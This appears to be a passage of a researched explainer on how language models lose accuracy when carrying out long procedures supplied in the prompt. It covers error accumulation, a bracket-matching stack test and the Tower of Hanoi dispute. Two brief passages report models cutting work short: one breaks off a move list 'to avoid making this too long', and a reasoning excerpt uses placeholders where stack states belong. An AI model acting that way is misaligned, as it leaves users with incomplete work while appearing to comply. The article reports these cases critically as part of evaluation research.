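# Do language models stay accurate on long procedures when the prompt gives them the algorithm? The evidence and the "illusion of state"

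## What it means for a language model to carry out an algorithm

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An explicit-algorithm prompt gives the model a procedure, stated so fully that the model can follow it without having to invent any steps, and asks for the result on a particular input. In several studies, models answer such prompts correctly on short cases but lose accuracy, often sharply, as the cases get longer. Researchers disagree about the cause. The phrase "illusion of state" is now used for these failures, but it comes from a 2024 theorem about state-space models, a different family of networks from the transformers behind most chatbots.

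A model given a whole algorithm in its prompt still has to carry out each step correctly. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this. A prompt of this kind might give the model two numbers, x and y, and tell it to add them, subtract y from the sum, divide the result by y, multiply the quotient by the original sum, subtract the result of the second step, and return the answer. With x = 6 and y = 2, the successive values are 8, 6, 3, 24 and 18. The arithmetic is simple, and longer procedures only add more steps of the same kind, but average accuracy still fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

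The model can still make an arithmetic mistake or use the wrong earlier value (the last line above needs the 6 from the second step, not the 3 that came after it). It can skip lines, stop early, or never produce an answer in the required form. It can also reach the right answer without executing the procedure. The five lines above simplify to x²/y, so a model that used this shortcut would return 18. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the steps, which is why Panda and colleagues also counted the steps that appeared in each model's written working.

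### Knowing a method, choosing it, executing it

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, planning and execution in language models. Knowledge is information about the kinds of step and how to combine them, planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. Someone who knows long division and sees that a problem calls for it can still drop a digit when carrying it out. An explicit-algorithm prompt supplies the knowledge and the plan, so in principle only execution is left to the model.

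In their own test, the prompt contains a small dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn of the conversation then names one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model needs no outside facts and doesn't have to decide what to do next.

The distinction between planning and execution matters because a failure on a long puzzle can look like a failure to reason. Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have misread some results this way, since the models followed a correct plan for many steps before making an error. That seems a fair reading of those cases, though planning and execution are harder to separate outside simple tasks. To execute a procedure with branches, the model must choose which rule applies at each step. And where a problem has several correct plans, a model can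 depart from the one in the prompt and still reach the right answer.

### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. In their example, a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

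The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the prompt, the reply in progress and any reasoning tokens, which are the working that a model generates before its final answer. The reply usually has a tighter limit of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for that model, released in September 2026.

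Within a single run, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To update the current token's representation, it computes a relevance score for that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weight on token j is exp(score j) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the tokens in view. The update is the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens' representations. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, explain that a transformer uses several sets of weights in parallel, each of which can pick out a different kind of relation, and repeats the operation through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. The number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, and theorists build this into their definitions.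 Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), for example, treat depth as a constant throughout *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

So each token gets a bounded amount of step-by-step computation, and the model has to spread a long procedure over many tokens. According to Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, only the text passes from one run of the model to the next. If S is the text so far and M(S) is the token that the model produces from it, the next run starts from S with M(S) added to the end. In practice the software keeps a cache of internal values to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens.

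Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval they can add one word to the board. They could still solve a long problem if they wrote down the intermediate results they would need later. A shorter web version uses the example of finding the ninth Fibonacci number. The person writes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, and needs only the last two numbers to work out the next. A model can use the tokens it writes as memory in the same way.

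A model may use its written working differently from how a reader would interpret it. The person in the room could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 on reading it back. The board would look wrong, but the process would still work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can in principle use intermediate tokens to recognise regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check, if the number of tokens allowed is proportional to the length of the input. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them.

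A model can also lose access to text it has already written. Anthropic's interface normally removes the reasoning tokens of earlier turns before the next turn begins, except while the model is in the middle of using a tool. The model can then no longer read a subtotal that appeared only in its reasoning.

### State, and three kinds of length

State is the information that a procedure must carry from one step to the next. In a running total over the list 7, −3, 12, 5, the state is a single number, which goes from 7 to 4 to 16 to 21. Once the total is 16, the next step requires only that number and the next item, 5, not the earlier items. State tracking means keeping the total correct as each item arrives. Other algorithms need a larger state, such as a stack of open brackets or a table of partial results.

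Suppose the model computes 7 − 3 as 5 and does everything else correctly. The totals are then 7, 5, 17, 22, and the final answer is wrong. Step accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, measures only whether each update is correct given the value before it, so this run scores three out of four. It scores zero on task accuracy, which is the share of whole procedures that end in the correct result.

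The model can also reach the final total in two ways. It can add the last item to the last subtotal it wrote, which carries forward any earlier mistake. Or it can sum the whole list again, which avoids the earlier mistake but requires attention to every item and more computation within a single run. Someone who sees only the subtotals cannot tell which method the model used.

Saying that a task "gets longer" can refer to any of three quantities. Input length is how many items or tokens the model must read. The number of steps is how many times the state must change. Output length is how much the model must write. They come apart easily:

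| Task | Input length | Number of steps | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one price in a long catalogue | Long | One lookup | One number |
| Add 100 numbers, give the total only | 100 numbers | 100 | One number |
| Add 100 numbers, write every subtotal | 100 numbers | 100 | 100 numbers |
| Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, list every move | A few lines | 1,023 | 1,023 moves |

Studies often vary two or three of these together, which makes it impossible to attribute a fall in accuracy to any one of them. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, fit accuracy against a single "complexity" number. This can be either the input length or the output length, because on their tasks the two differ only by a rescaling that one of the fitted constants absorbs. A good fit therefore does not show which length reduces accuracy. Sinha and colleagues have more control because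 they can present 100 steps as 100 turns with one word each or as a single turn with 100 words. The model's own previous answers accumulate in the context only in the first arrangement.

A model can make no mistakes and still fail to finish a procedure because it runs out of output tokens. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. At ten tokens per move (a round figure for illustration), a full solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which fits within an output limit of 128,000. Adding a fourteenth disk raises the total to about 164,000, which exceeds the limit. Any reasoning tokens count toward the same limit.

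### How fast should accuracy fall?

Some decline with length is just arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. The 50% horizon, the number of steps at which task accuracy drops to one half, follows from setting pⁿ = 0.5 and solving:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The horizon is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten multiplies the horizon by ten, so a difference too small to notice on single steps can decide whether a long procedure succeeds. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, and 200 steps 13% of the time.

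We should therefore expect an imperfect executor's accuracy to fall as the procedure gets longer. The interesting question is whether the observed accuracy falls faster than pⁿ, and if so, why.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same curve for AI agents on software and research tasks, with length measured in the minutes a human would need. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. Ord offered the curve partly as a baseline, so that departures from it could help identify what agents do wrong or right. In 2026 he revised his reading of the data and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

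Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why that conclusion does not follow from the kind of curve Ord was using. The curve pools tasks of unequal difficulty, so the failure rate appears to decline even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.999. Pooled accuracy is 67% at 10 steps. A single constant rate would predict 45% at 20 steps, but pooled accuracy is 55%, because most of the hard tasks have failed by step 10 and those still running are mainly easy ones.

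The averages from Panda and colleagues can mislead in the same way. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies a p of about 0.91, which would leave roughly one success in 6,500 at 95 steps, but the actual figure was one in five. This difference isn't good evidence that models get steadier as they go, because the average combines strong models with weak ones that did badly at every length, and it counts missing answers as errors.

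Pooling runs with different values of p can make accuracy fall more slowly than pⁿ, but not faster, because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. If every run has its own constant p, and the mix of runs is the same at both lengths, pooled accuracy at 2n steps cannot be lower than the square of accuracy at n steps. For example, if accuracy is 90% at 50 steps, it should be at least 81% at 100. If a test finds 60% instead, something other than constant, independent errors must be at work, perhaps only that the individual steps got harder. A fall slower than pⁿ is much less informative, because pooling alone can produce it.

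It is even better to score each step, or to run the same task at several lengths, which Zhao recommends and explicit-algorithm tests make easy. Raju and Netrapalli ran eight repetitive tasks over a range of lengths and report that the constant-error formula fits their measurements poorly.

Researchers have several explanations for why accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. Small errors that are harmless alone may build up until the output changes, and a model may also err more often once its own mistakes are in its context (self-conditioning). Long inputs may weaken attention, because weights that always sum to one are spread over more tokens (attention dilution). The architecture has a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to carry a state through arbitrarily many steps. The model may have learned to handle only the lengths and formats in its training data, and so lack length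 generalisation, which is correct performance on longer inputs. Or the procedure may need more written working than the output limit allows.

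## The bracket-matching test given to frontier models

Programs that check brackets usually use a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking While Listening*, gave three frontier models a stack algorithm in pseudocode and asked them to run it on strings of brackets. The models' accuracy fell rapidly as the strings got longer. A small network the researchers had trained for the task stayed fairly accurate on strings of 100,000 characters. Most of the paper is about that network, and the test demonstrates its strengths more than it explains why the frontier models fail.

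### The task

Strings of properly nested brackets form what mathematicians call a Dyck language. Dyck-(30, 5) has 30 types of bracket and allows at most five to be open at once. After each character of the input, the model must output the bracket that would close the most recently opened one, or an asterisk if none is open. For the input `([]{})`, the correct output is `)])})*`:

| Step | Character read | Change to the stack | Stack afterwards | Output |
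|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | add `(` | `(` | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | add `[` | `( [` | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | remove `[` | `(` | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | add `{` | `( {` | `}` |
| 5 | `}` | remove `{` | `(` | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | remove `(` | empty | `*` |

Earlier work posed the task as predicting the next character, which has no single right answer because a new bracket of any type may open. Asking only for the closing bracket leaves one correct output at every position.

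The score is token accuracy, the share of output characters that are correct. This is stricter than the step accuracy of Sinha and colleagues, which counts an update as correct if it follows from the state just before it. If a model forgets to remove `[` at step 3 and makes no other mistake, it outputs `]` at step 3, `}` at step 4, `]` at step 5 and `)` at step 6. Three of the six outputs are wrong, although the model carried out five of the six updates correctly.

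With 30 bracket types and at most five levels of nesting, there are about 25 million possible stacks, so 25 bits are enough to record the current one. A longer string takes more steps but doesn't increase the amount of state the model must track, and the theorem behind the phrase "illusion of state" does not rule out a fixed-depth network solving the task.

### The prompt

The prompt assigns the model the role of a deterministic stack machine. It lists the 30 bracket pairs: four pairs of punctuation marks, and 26 pairs of letters in which a capital opens and the matching lower-case letter closes. It then gives the pseudocode. For each character in order, the model adds the character to the stack if it is an opening bracket, or removes the top item if it is a closing bracket. The model then appends the partner of whatever is now on top. The procedure never checks that a closing bracket matches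 the one it removes, but this check is unnecessary for valid strings.

Under the remaining instructions, the model must start with an empty stack, work strictly from left to right, and not guess, summarise or skip steps. It must return only a string of exactly the same length as the input, without describing the reasoning, the stack or the steps. The model may not use tools, which the researchers also disabled.

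That last rule applies only to the reply, so the models could still generate reasoning tokens first. The prompt allows for this by including an instruction to fix any length mismatch found during reasoning.

### The test strings

The strings in the frontier-model comparison are much more regular than the rules of Dyck-(30, 5) require. Each starts with one or more opening brackets that never close, followed by pairs that open and close immediately. The paper calls these 1-regular runs. A short example is `MNnSsXx`, for which the correct output is `mnmsmxm`.

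The even-numbered outputs in this example require no memory, since each is the partner of the character just read. The odd-numbered outputs are always `m`, because the `M` at the start is still open. A model that forgot the `M` and got everything else right would score about 50%, which is why Takashiro and colleagues treat 50% as the chance level. (Guessing at random among 30 brackets and an asterisk would score about 3%.)

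The model therefore has to remember one bracket for a long time, but it never has to work back down through a deep stack. It could produce a perfect answer without keeping a stack at all, by writing `m` at every odd position and the partner of the latest character at every even one. A high score on these strings would be weak evidence that a model had executed the pseudocode.

A language model may find it harder to keep its place. The pseudocode loops over "each character", so the model must also track which character comes next. Suppose it skips the pair `Nn` and does everything else right. All its later outputs then appear two positions early. The `m`s still line up, because they recur every two characters, but the other outputs match only by coincidence, so accuracy from that point on is about 52%. If the model drops a single output instead, the `m`s are also in the wrong places, and accuracy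 from there is about 3%. A score near 50% can therefore mean either that the model forgot the first bracket or that it remembered the bracket but lost its place. The paper also doesn't say how to score answers of the wrong length, which would affect the score of a model that lost its place.

### The frontier models' results

The three models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.1, all current in November 2025. The researchers did not train them further, and they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. For each model, they found the longest input for which the reasoning and answer together fit within the output budget. They then generated 100 strings of that length and measured token accuracy.

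All three models became rapidly less accurate as length increased. The paper shows the scores only as curves, so it gives no exact accuracy at any length. It is also unclear how the researchers obtained the points at shorter lengths, since the protocol mentions only strings of the maximum length. They may have run shorter strings separately, or they may have scored the opening parts of the long ones. In the second case, every run had the same input length, and the curves show how accuracy changes with position in the answer.

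The curves are easy to over-interpret because token accuracy can fall steeply with length even when a model is no more likely to slip late in a string than early. If every output had the same chance of being wrong and mistakes did not carry over, token accuracy would be the same at every length, while accuracy on whole procedures would fall as pⁿ. A fall in token accuracy therefore means either that outputs become less reliable later on or that mistakes persist. Suppose a model skips a pair about once in every thousand characters, with the same chance anywhere in the string, and never realigns. Its token accuracy would be about 98% on strings of 100 characters, 82% at 1,000 and 61% at 5,000.

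### The output budget

Takashiro and colleagues note that the models' reasoning tokens counted toward their output limits, which restricted the length of string they could test. The limit was 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64,000 for the other two models. If, for illustration, a model used 20 tokens per character to record the stack, it would reach 32,000 tokens after 1,600 characters, before writing any of the answer. The researchers describe their own network's longest strings as two orders of magnitude longer than the frontier models', which suggests that the frontier models got no further than about a thousand characters.

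Choosing lengths that fit the budget prevents answers from being cut off, but it doesn't ensure that a model uses its budget to carry out the algorithm. The paper reproduces part of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning on a string of about 300 characters. The model copies out the input, writes that it will count the characters, and starts copying the input again but stops partway. It then writes two stack trace entries with placeholders such as "[previous stack state]" where the brackets should be, and goes on to describe the procedure in general terms. It does note that the output keeps returning to `m`, which is the regularity that makes the stack unnecessary.

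If the excerpt is what the model wrote, the model was not recording the state in its reasoning tokens and would have needed another way to reach an accurate answer. But some providers return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. The shift from verbatim copying to vague description would fit a summary, and the original might have recorded every stack. Takashiro and colleagues include the excerpt only to illustrate the protocol, and one truncated example cannot explain the scores.

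### The fast-slow recurrent model

The researchers' own network, the Fast Slow Recurrent Model, is recurrent, which means that it carries a fixed-size internal state from one input to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates this state once for each input. The fast-slow model updates it several times before the next input arrives, and never resets it within a string. One update is

X(t+1) = Π(X(t) + γ F(X(t), C(t)))

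X is the state, a set of vectors, and C is the encoded form of the current bracket. F is a learned function that mixes the two, γ is a learned step size, and Π rescales the vectors to length one so they cannot grow or shrink over a long run. F uses the same weights at every update. For the bracket task, the researchers stacked two such layers, and the second works on the last four outputs of the first.

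The training data were 10,000 random strings of 10 to 40 characters, with at most five brackets open. The network has roughly 1.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than a frontier model. In the latest version of the paper, it scores about 80% on strings of 100,000 characters, while an April 2026 version reported about 90%. Half of the outputs on these strings need no memory. If the network gets all of those right, 80% overall means it gets about 60% of the others right, so it has not kept the first bracket perfectly. Judged by task accuracy, a run with 20,000 wrong outputs clearly fails. The researchers also picked the training run that did best on strings of 2,560 characters, which favours their network somewhat.

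Comparing other networks that had the same training may be more informative. The researchers trained an LSTM (an older recurrent design), a transformer and Mamba-2 (a state-space model) on the same short strings. On longer random strings, only the plain transformer did badly. On 1-regular runs of up to 2,560 characters, all three eventually fell to 50% because they did not retain the bracket at the start. These networks had between 16 and 37 million parameters, so lack of size did not cause the failure. The LSTM and Mamba-2 failed even though they carry a state from step to step. Carrying a state is evidently not enough if training on short strings doesn't teach the network to retain it.

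To check whether the fast-slow model had also learned to remember only a single bracket, Takashiro and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal values. The probes could recover all five levels of the stack from the fast-slow model on random strings of 2,560 characters. In the other networks, they mostly recovered only the top item or missed brackets that had been open for a long time. The fast-slow model also handled an increase in maximum depth from five to ten better than the others, and together these results are better evidence of a working stack than the headline score.

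Tests on a different task, finding the shortest path through a maze, suggest that the repeated updates help. The researchers trained the network on mazes of 19 × 19 cells, showing it only a small window at a time, and tested it on mazes of 39 × 39. It solved 31% of the larger mazes with one update per observation, 61% with five, and 67% with eight. Replacing the five repeated updates with five separate layers, each with its own weights, lowered accuracy to 51%, and using ten separate layers lowered it to 44%. With five updates, the network ran about three times slower than the transformer and Mamba-2. Results also varied with the random starting weights, and the researchers have tried the design only on small synthetic tasks.

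### Why the two kinds of model are not like for like

The frontier models and the recurrent network had to do noticeably different jobs:

| | Prompted frontier models | Fast-slow recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Pseudocode in the prompt | 10,000 training strings with correct outputs |
| Input | Tokens, which can hold several characters | One bracket at a time |
| Timing of the output | After the whole string | After each bracket |
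| Keeping its place | Left to the model | Built into the set-up |
| Limit on length | 32,000 or 64,000 output tokens | No output budget |

Both the frontier models and the recurrent network had advantages in this test. Takashiro and colleagues give the advantage to the frontier models, which are far larger and have the exact algorithm. But the recurrent network was trained only on this task, and it receives a bracket and makes a prediction in strict alternation, so it cannot skip a character or return an answer of the wrong length. The result shows that a small specialist network can learn to track this state over long sequences, but not that it is better at following instructions, because it received none. To handle a new set of bracket pairs, the frontier models would need an edited prompt, and the recurrent network would need new training.

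As another baseline, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available language model with about four billion parameters, by continuing its training on examples of the bracket task. This comparison is fairer because both Qwen and the recurrent network have learned from bracket strings. It still doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since Qwen had already been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, while the recurrent network was trained from scratch. The result is also weak evidence of how well a much larger model follows pseudocode, because Qwen is small and learned the task from examples.

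### What the test leaves tangled together

The test shows that three strong models of late 2025, given the full rule and no tools, could not reliably return long outputs on a task that a few lines of code solve perfectly. Misunderstanding the rule is unlikely to explain this, because a model that had misunderstood it would also do badly on short strings. Every prompt included the pseudocode, so the test cannot show whether supplying it helped.

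The test also varies all three kinds of length at once, since a string of 1,000 characters means 1,000 characters to read, 1,000 updates to the stack and 1,000 characters to write. A yes-or-no question would remove the long answer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asks models whether a string with three types of bracket is properly nested. About half the strings are, and the rest are made by deleting a bracket. A properly nested string always has an even number of characters, so a model could in principle spot the damaged ones by counting, but the paper reports evidence that models did not use this shortcut. A single answer doesn't show where an error occurred, however. Asking for only the last output of the Dyck task would also keep the answer's length fixed as the input grows.

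Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, also complicates the test. The pseudocode works on characters, but a language model receives tokens, and a pair like `<>` or `()` may well arrive as one token. The model then has to identify the characters in each token, and distinguish capitals from lower-case letters, before it can apply the rule. If one output token holds several characters, the model must also compute several stack updates in a single run of the network. Putting a space between characters would be an easy way to check whether tokenisation affects the results, although it would also lengthen the input.

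Models can fail bracket tasks even when the input is very short. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) describes an unbalanced string of about ten parentheses that GPT-5.2 often called balanced, even with its reasoning mode on. The string was found by searching through many patterns, so the result doesn't show how often the model gets short strings wrong. But it does mean that some of the errors on long strings could be unrelated to length.

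The ban on visible working is the hardest of these factors to assess. Models that reason before answering may lose nothing by it, since they can track the stack in their hidden reasoning. But an instruction not to describe the stack could also make them less likely to write it down even there, and they would then have to produce a thousand correct characters without a record of the state. Running the same strings with and without the ban, with enough token budget for a full trace, would show which happens. Some newer models can output up to 128,000 tokens, four times the limit that Takashiro and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.5, which leaves more room for such a trace.

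## Does supplying the algorithm help? Comparisons with and without it

The bracket and arithmetic tests by Panda and colleagues can't show how much the algorithm helps, because every prompt included it. To measure its effect, researchers have to test the same models on the same problems with and without it.

Putting an algorithm in the prompt could help in two ways. It supplies a method when the model can't produce one itself. If the model can produce a method but carries it out badly, the prompt may still change how it works, for example by leading it to write down the state after each step. If the prompt does neither, accuracy should be about the same with the algorithm as without it.

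### Describing an algorithm and demonstrating it

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) introduced algorithmic prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples with every step of the algorithm written out. Compared with the best earlier prompts, this cut errors by a factor of about ten on long parity problems (deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s), nine on addition, five on multiplication and two on subtraction.

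These prompts demonstrated an algorithm instead of only describing it. A description of the parity algorithm might read "start at even, and switch between even and odd at every 1". A demonstration on the string 1011 would read "start, even; read 1, odd; read 0, odd; read 1, even; read 1, odd". The demonstration conveys the rule and also shows the model how to write out the state as text that the network can use as input in later runs. Showing this layout may have contributed as much to the gains in 2022 as supplying the algorithm did, because models at the time did not routinely generate long reasoning before they answered.

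A prompt can also include some of the algorithm's output. *GridRoute* (2025), a benchmark for planning routes on a grid, gives a classical search algorithm as guidance in some prompts and includes paths or decisions the algorithm has already produced in others. Higher accuracy with those outputs would be poor evidence that the model can execute the algorithm, because some of the steps have already been carried out for it.

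Worked examples may not help much on problems longer than the examples themselves. The 2024 case study *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* tested two leading models on Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks in a given order. Worked examples helped appreciably only when they were very specific to the type of problem, and the benefit shrank quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples. By contrast, *LLMs Can Plan Only if We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that prompts that have the model imitate a search algorithm beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. The two findings can both be true, since an overall benchmark score can rise even if the gains fade on the largest problems.

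### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

In the best-known comparison, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles and repeated the test on two of them with an algorithm in the prompt.

One of the two was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. This gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

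The main experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning tokens, DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models (R1 and V3), and OpenAI's o3-mini. For each puzzle size, the researchers analysed 25 answers per model, keeping only those in the requested format. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move, and an answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. With reasoning on, Claude was almost perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy was close to zero with slightly more.

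The researchers then added pseudocode for the recursive method above to the usual prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They had expected the pseudocode to help, because finding a solution should take far more computation than following one.

This is good evidence that the models were not held back by lacking a method, but weaker evidence that they cannot follow instructions. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models very probably knew the algorithm already, in which case both versions of the test measured how well they executed the same method. The prompt also let the model use the algorithm as a scratchpad but did not require it to.

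Apple's pseudocode is also recursive. To run it by hand, the model has to track the disks and every call of the procedure that it has started but not finished, up to ten calls for ten disks. Raju and Netrapalli gave their models a rule with much less to remember. The position of the rightmost 1 in the binary form of the move number, counted from the right, shows which disk to move, starting with the smallest. Move 6 is 110 in binary, with its rightmost 1 in the second place, so the second smallest disk moves. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so that the number of steps could change while the puzzle stayed the same. They also labelled the disks in random order to rule out memorised solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still became much less accurate as c grew. Raju and Netrapalli didn't include a version without the rule, but their result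 makes it unlikely that awkward recursive pseudocode was the whole problem in Apple's tests.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the familiarity objection with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping. Red checkers at one end of a row must swap places with blue checkers at the other end, by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. With n checkers of each colour, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four of each. Here too the models did no better with an algorithm. But the pseudocode for this puzzle is a backtracking search, which tries moves in turn and undoes those that lead nowhere. A model that followed it would still have to find the solution, and might need many more steps than the solution contains, so this test does not show how models perform when they only have to execute an unfamiliar method.

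### Did the models run out of room?

Critics of the Apple study argued that it had measured the length of the answer more than the quality of the reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, solutions have the following lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Output tokens | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
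| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could write out the 15-disk solution within the token limit, however well it understood the puzzle. Even 12 disks could be too many for a model that reasons at length before answering. Lawsen added that models sometimes stop early on purpose. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, they did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen's comment had started as a joke. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

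Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple group used a boat for three in the larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, but they had scored the models as failing them.

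Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the original paper tested models without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on River Crossing and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved the smaller cases. It then solved one with 20 pairs, after a simulation showed that its first plan did not work. GPT-4o, with the same tool, failed the 20-pair case because it ran a bad plan without checking it.

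### What survives of the dispute

The output limit can explain failures at 13 disks and above, but not the collapse the Apple group reported, which came when a complete answer needed only a few per cent of the budget. Lawsen concedes in the corrected version of his comment that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests instead that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can output. The reported failures began at seven or eight disks, although Khan and colleagues say they match a ceiling of about 13, which follows from their estimate of 8 tokens per move.

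In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported that the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. These mistakes count against early stopping as a general explanation, because a model that merely cut its answer short would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, and the simulator would find no illegal one.

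As the number of disks rose, the reasoning models at first generated more reasoning tokens, but near the point of collapse they began to generate fewer, even though most runs were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Apple group interprets it as evidence of a basic limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty. The drop does show that the token limit was not the constraint, but it could have other causes. For example, a model that has learned to avoid very long answers might also cut its reasoning short on a puzzle that plainly needs hundreds of moves.

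Random token selection did not cause the failures either. When the researchers set DeepSeek R1's temperature to zero, it failed at eight disks. At the normal temperature, it solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

The strongest objection to the word "collapse" is that errors accumulate over a long solution. Khan and colleagues point out that the Apple paper never compares its results with the accuracy expected from a constant error rate per move. With a constant rate, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve 73% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. Accuracy would therefore fall sharply as disks were added, even though the model was no more likely to get any single move wrong. A constant rate fits less well with Apple's observation that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move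 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

The Apple group made an error by including impossible River Crossing puzzles, but this does not affect its comparison with and without the algorithm, which used only the other two puzzles mentioned above. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

On tool use, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. A model that writes a correct program can produce the algorithm, but the computer executes it. This is a sensible way to solve the puzzle and a fair test of what a deployed system can do, but it gives little evidence about whether the model itself can carry out a long procedure, which Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure. Lawsen's program test strengthens one part of their case, because it confirms that the models could write the method as a program even though they could not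 reliably write out its steps.

### Newer models on the same puzzle

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the one-pass version of the Tower of Hanoi and found a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, close to the Apple result.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all from the second half of 2025. The models did well on small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy dropped abruptly past a threshold that differed from puzzle to puzzle, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The study varied the puzzles' difficulty but not the instructions, so it shows that the decline continued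 in newer models but not whether supplying an algorithm would have reduced it.

On the Tower of Hanoi, a model that faithfully ran the correct algorithm but slipped at a small, constant rate would show an abrupt fall in accuracy as disks were added, as the formula for success given by Utsho and colleagues implies. They treat such a fall as a sign that models rely on rough heuristics, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually, but that inference doesn't hold for this puzzle. The number of disks a model can handle also depends heavily on how the test divides up the work, and a system that splits the puzzle into many separate calls has completed more than a million moves.

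### The 8-puzzle

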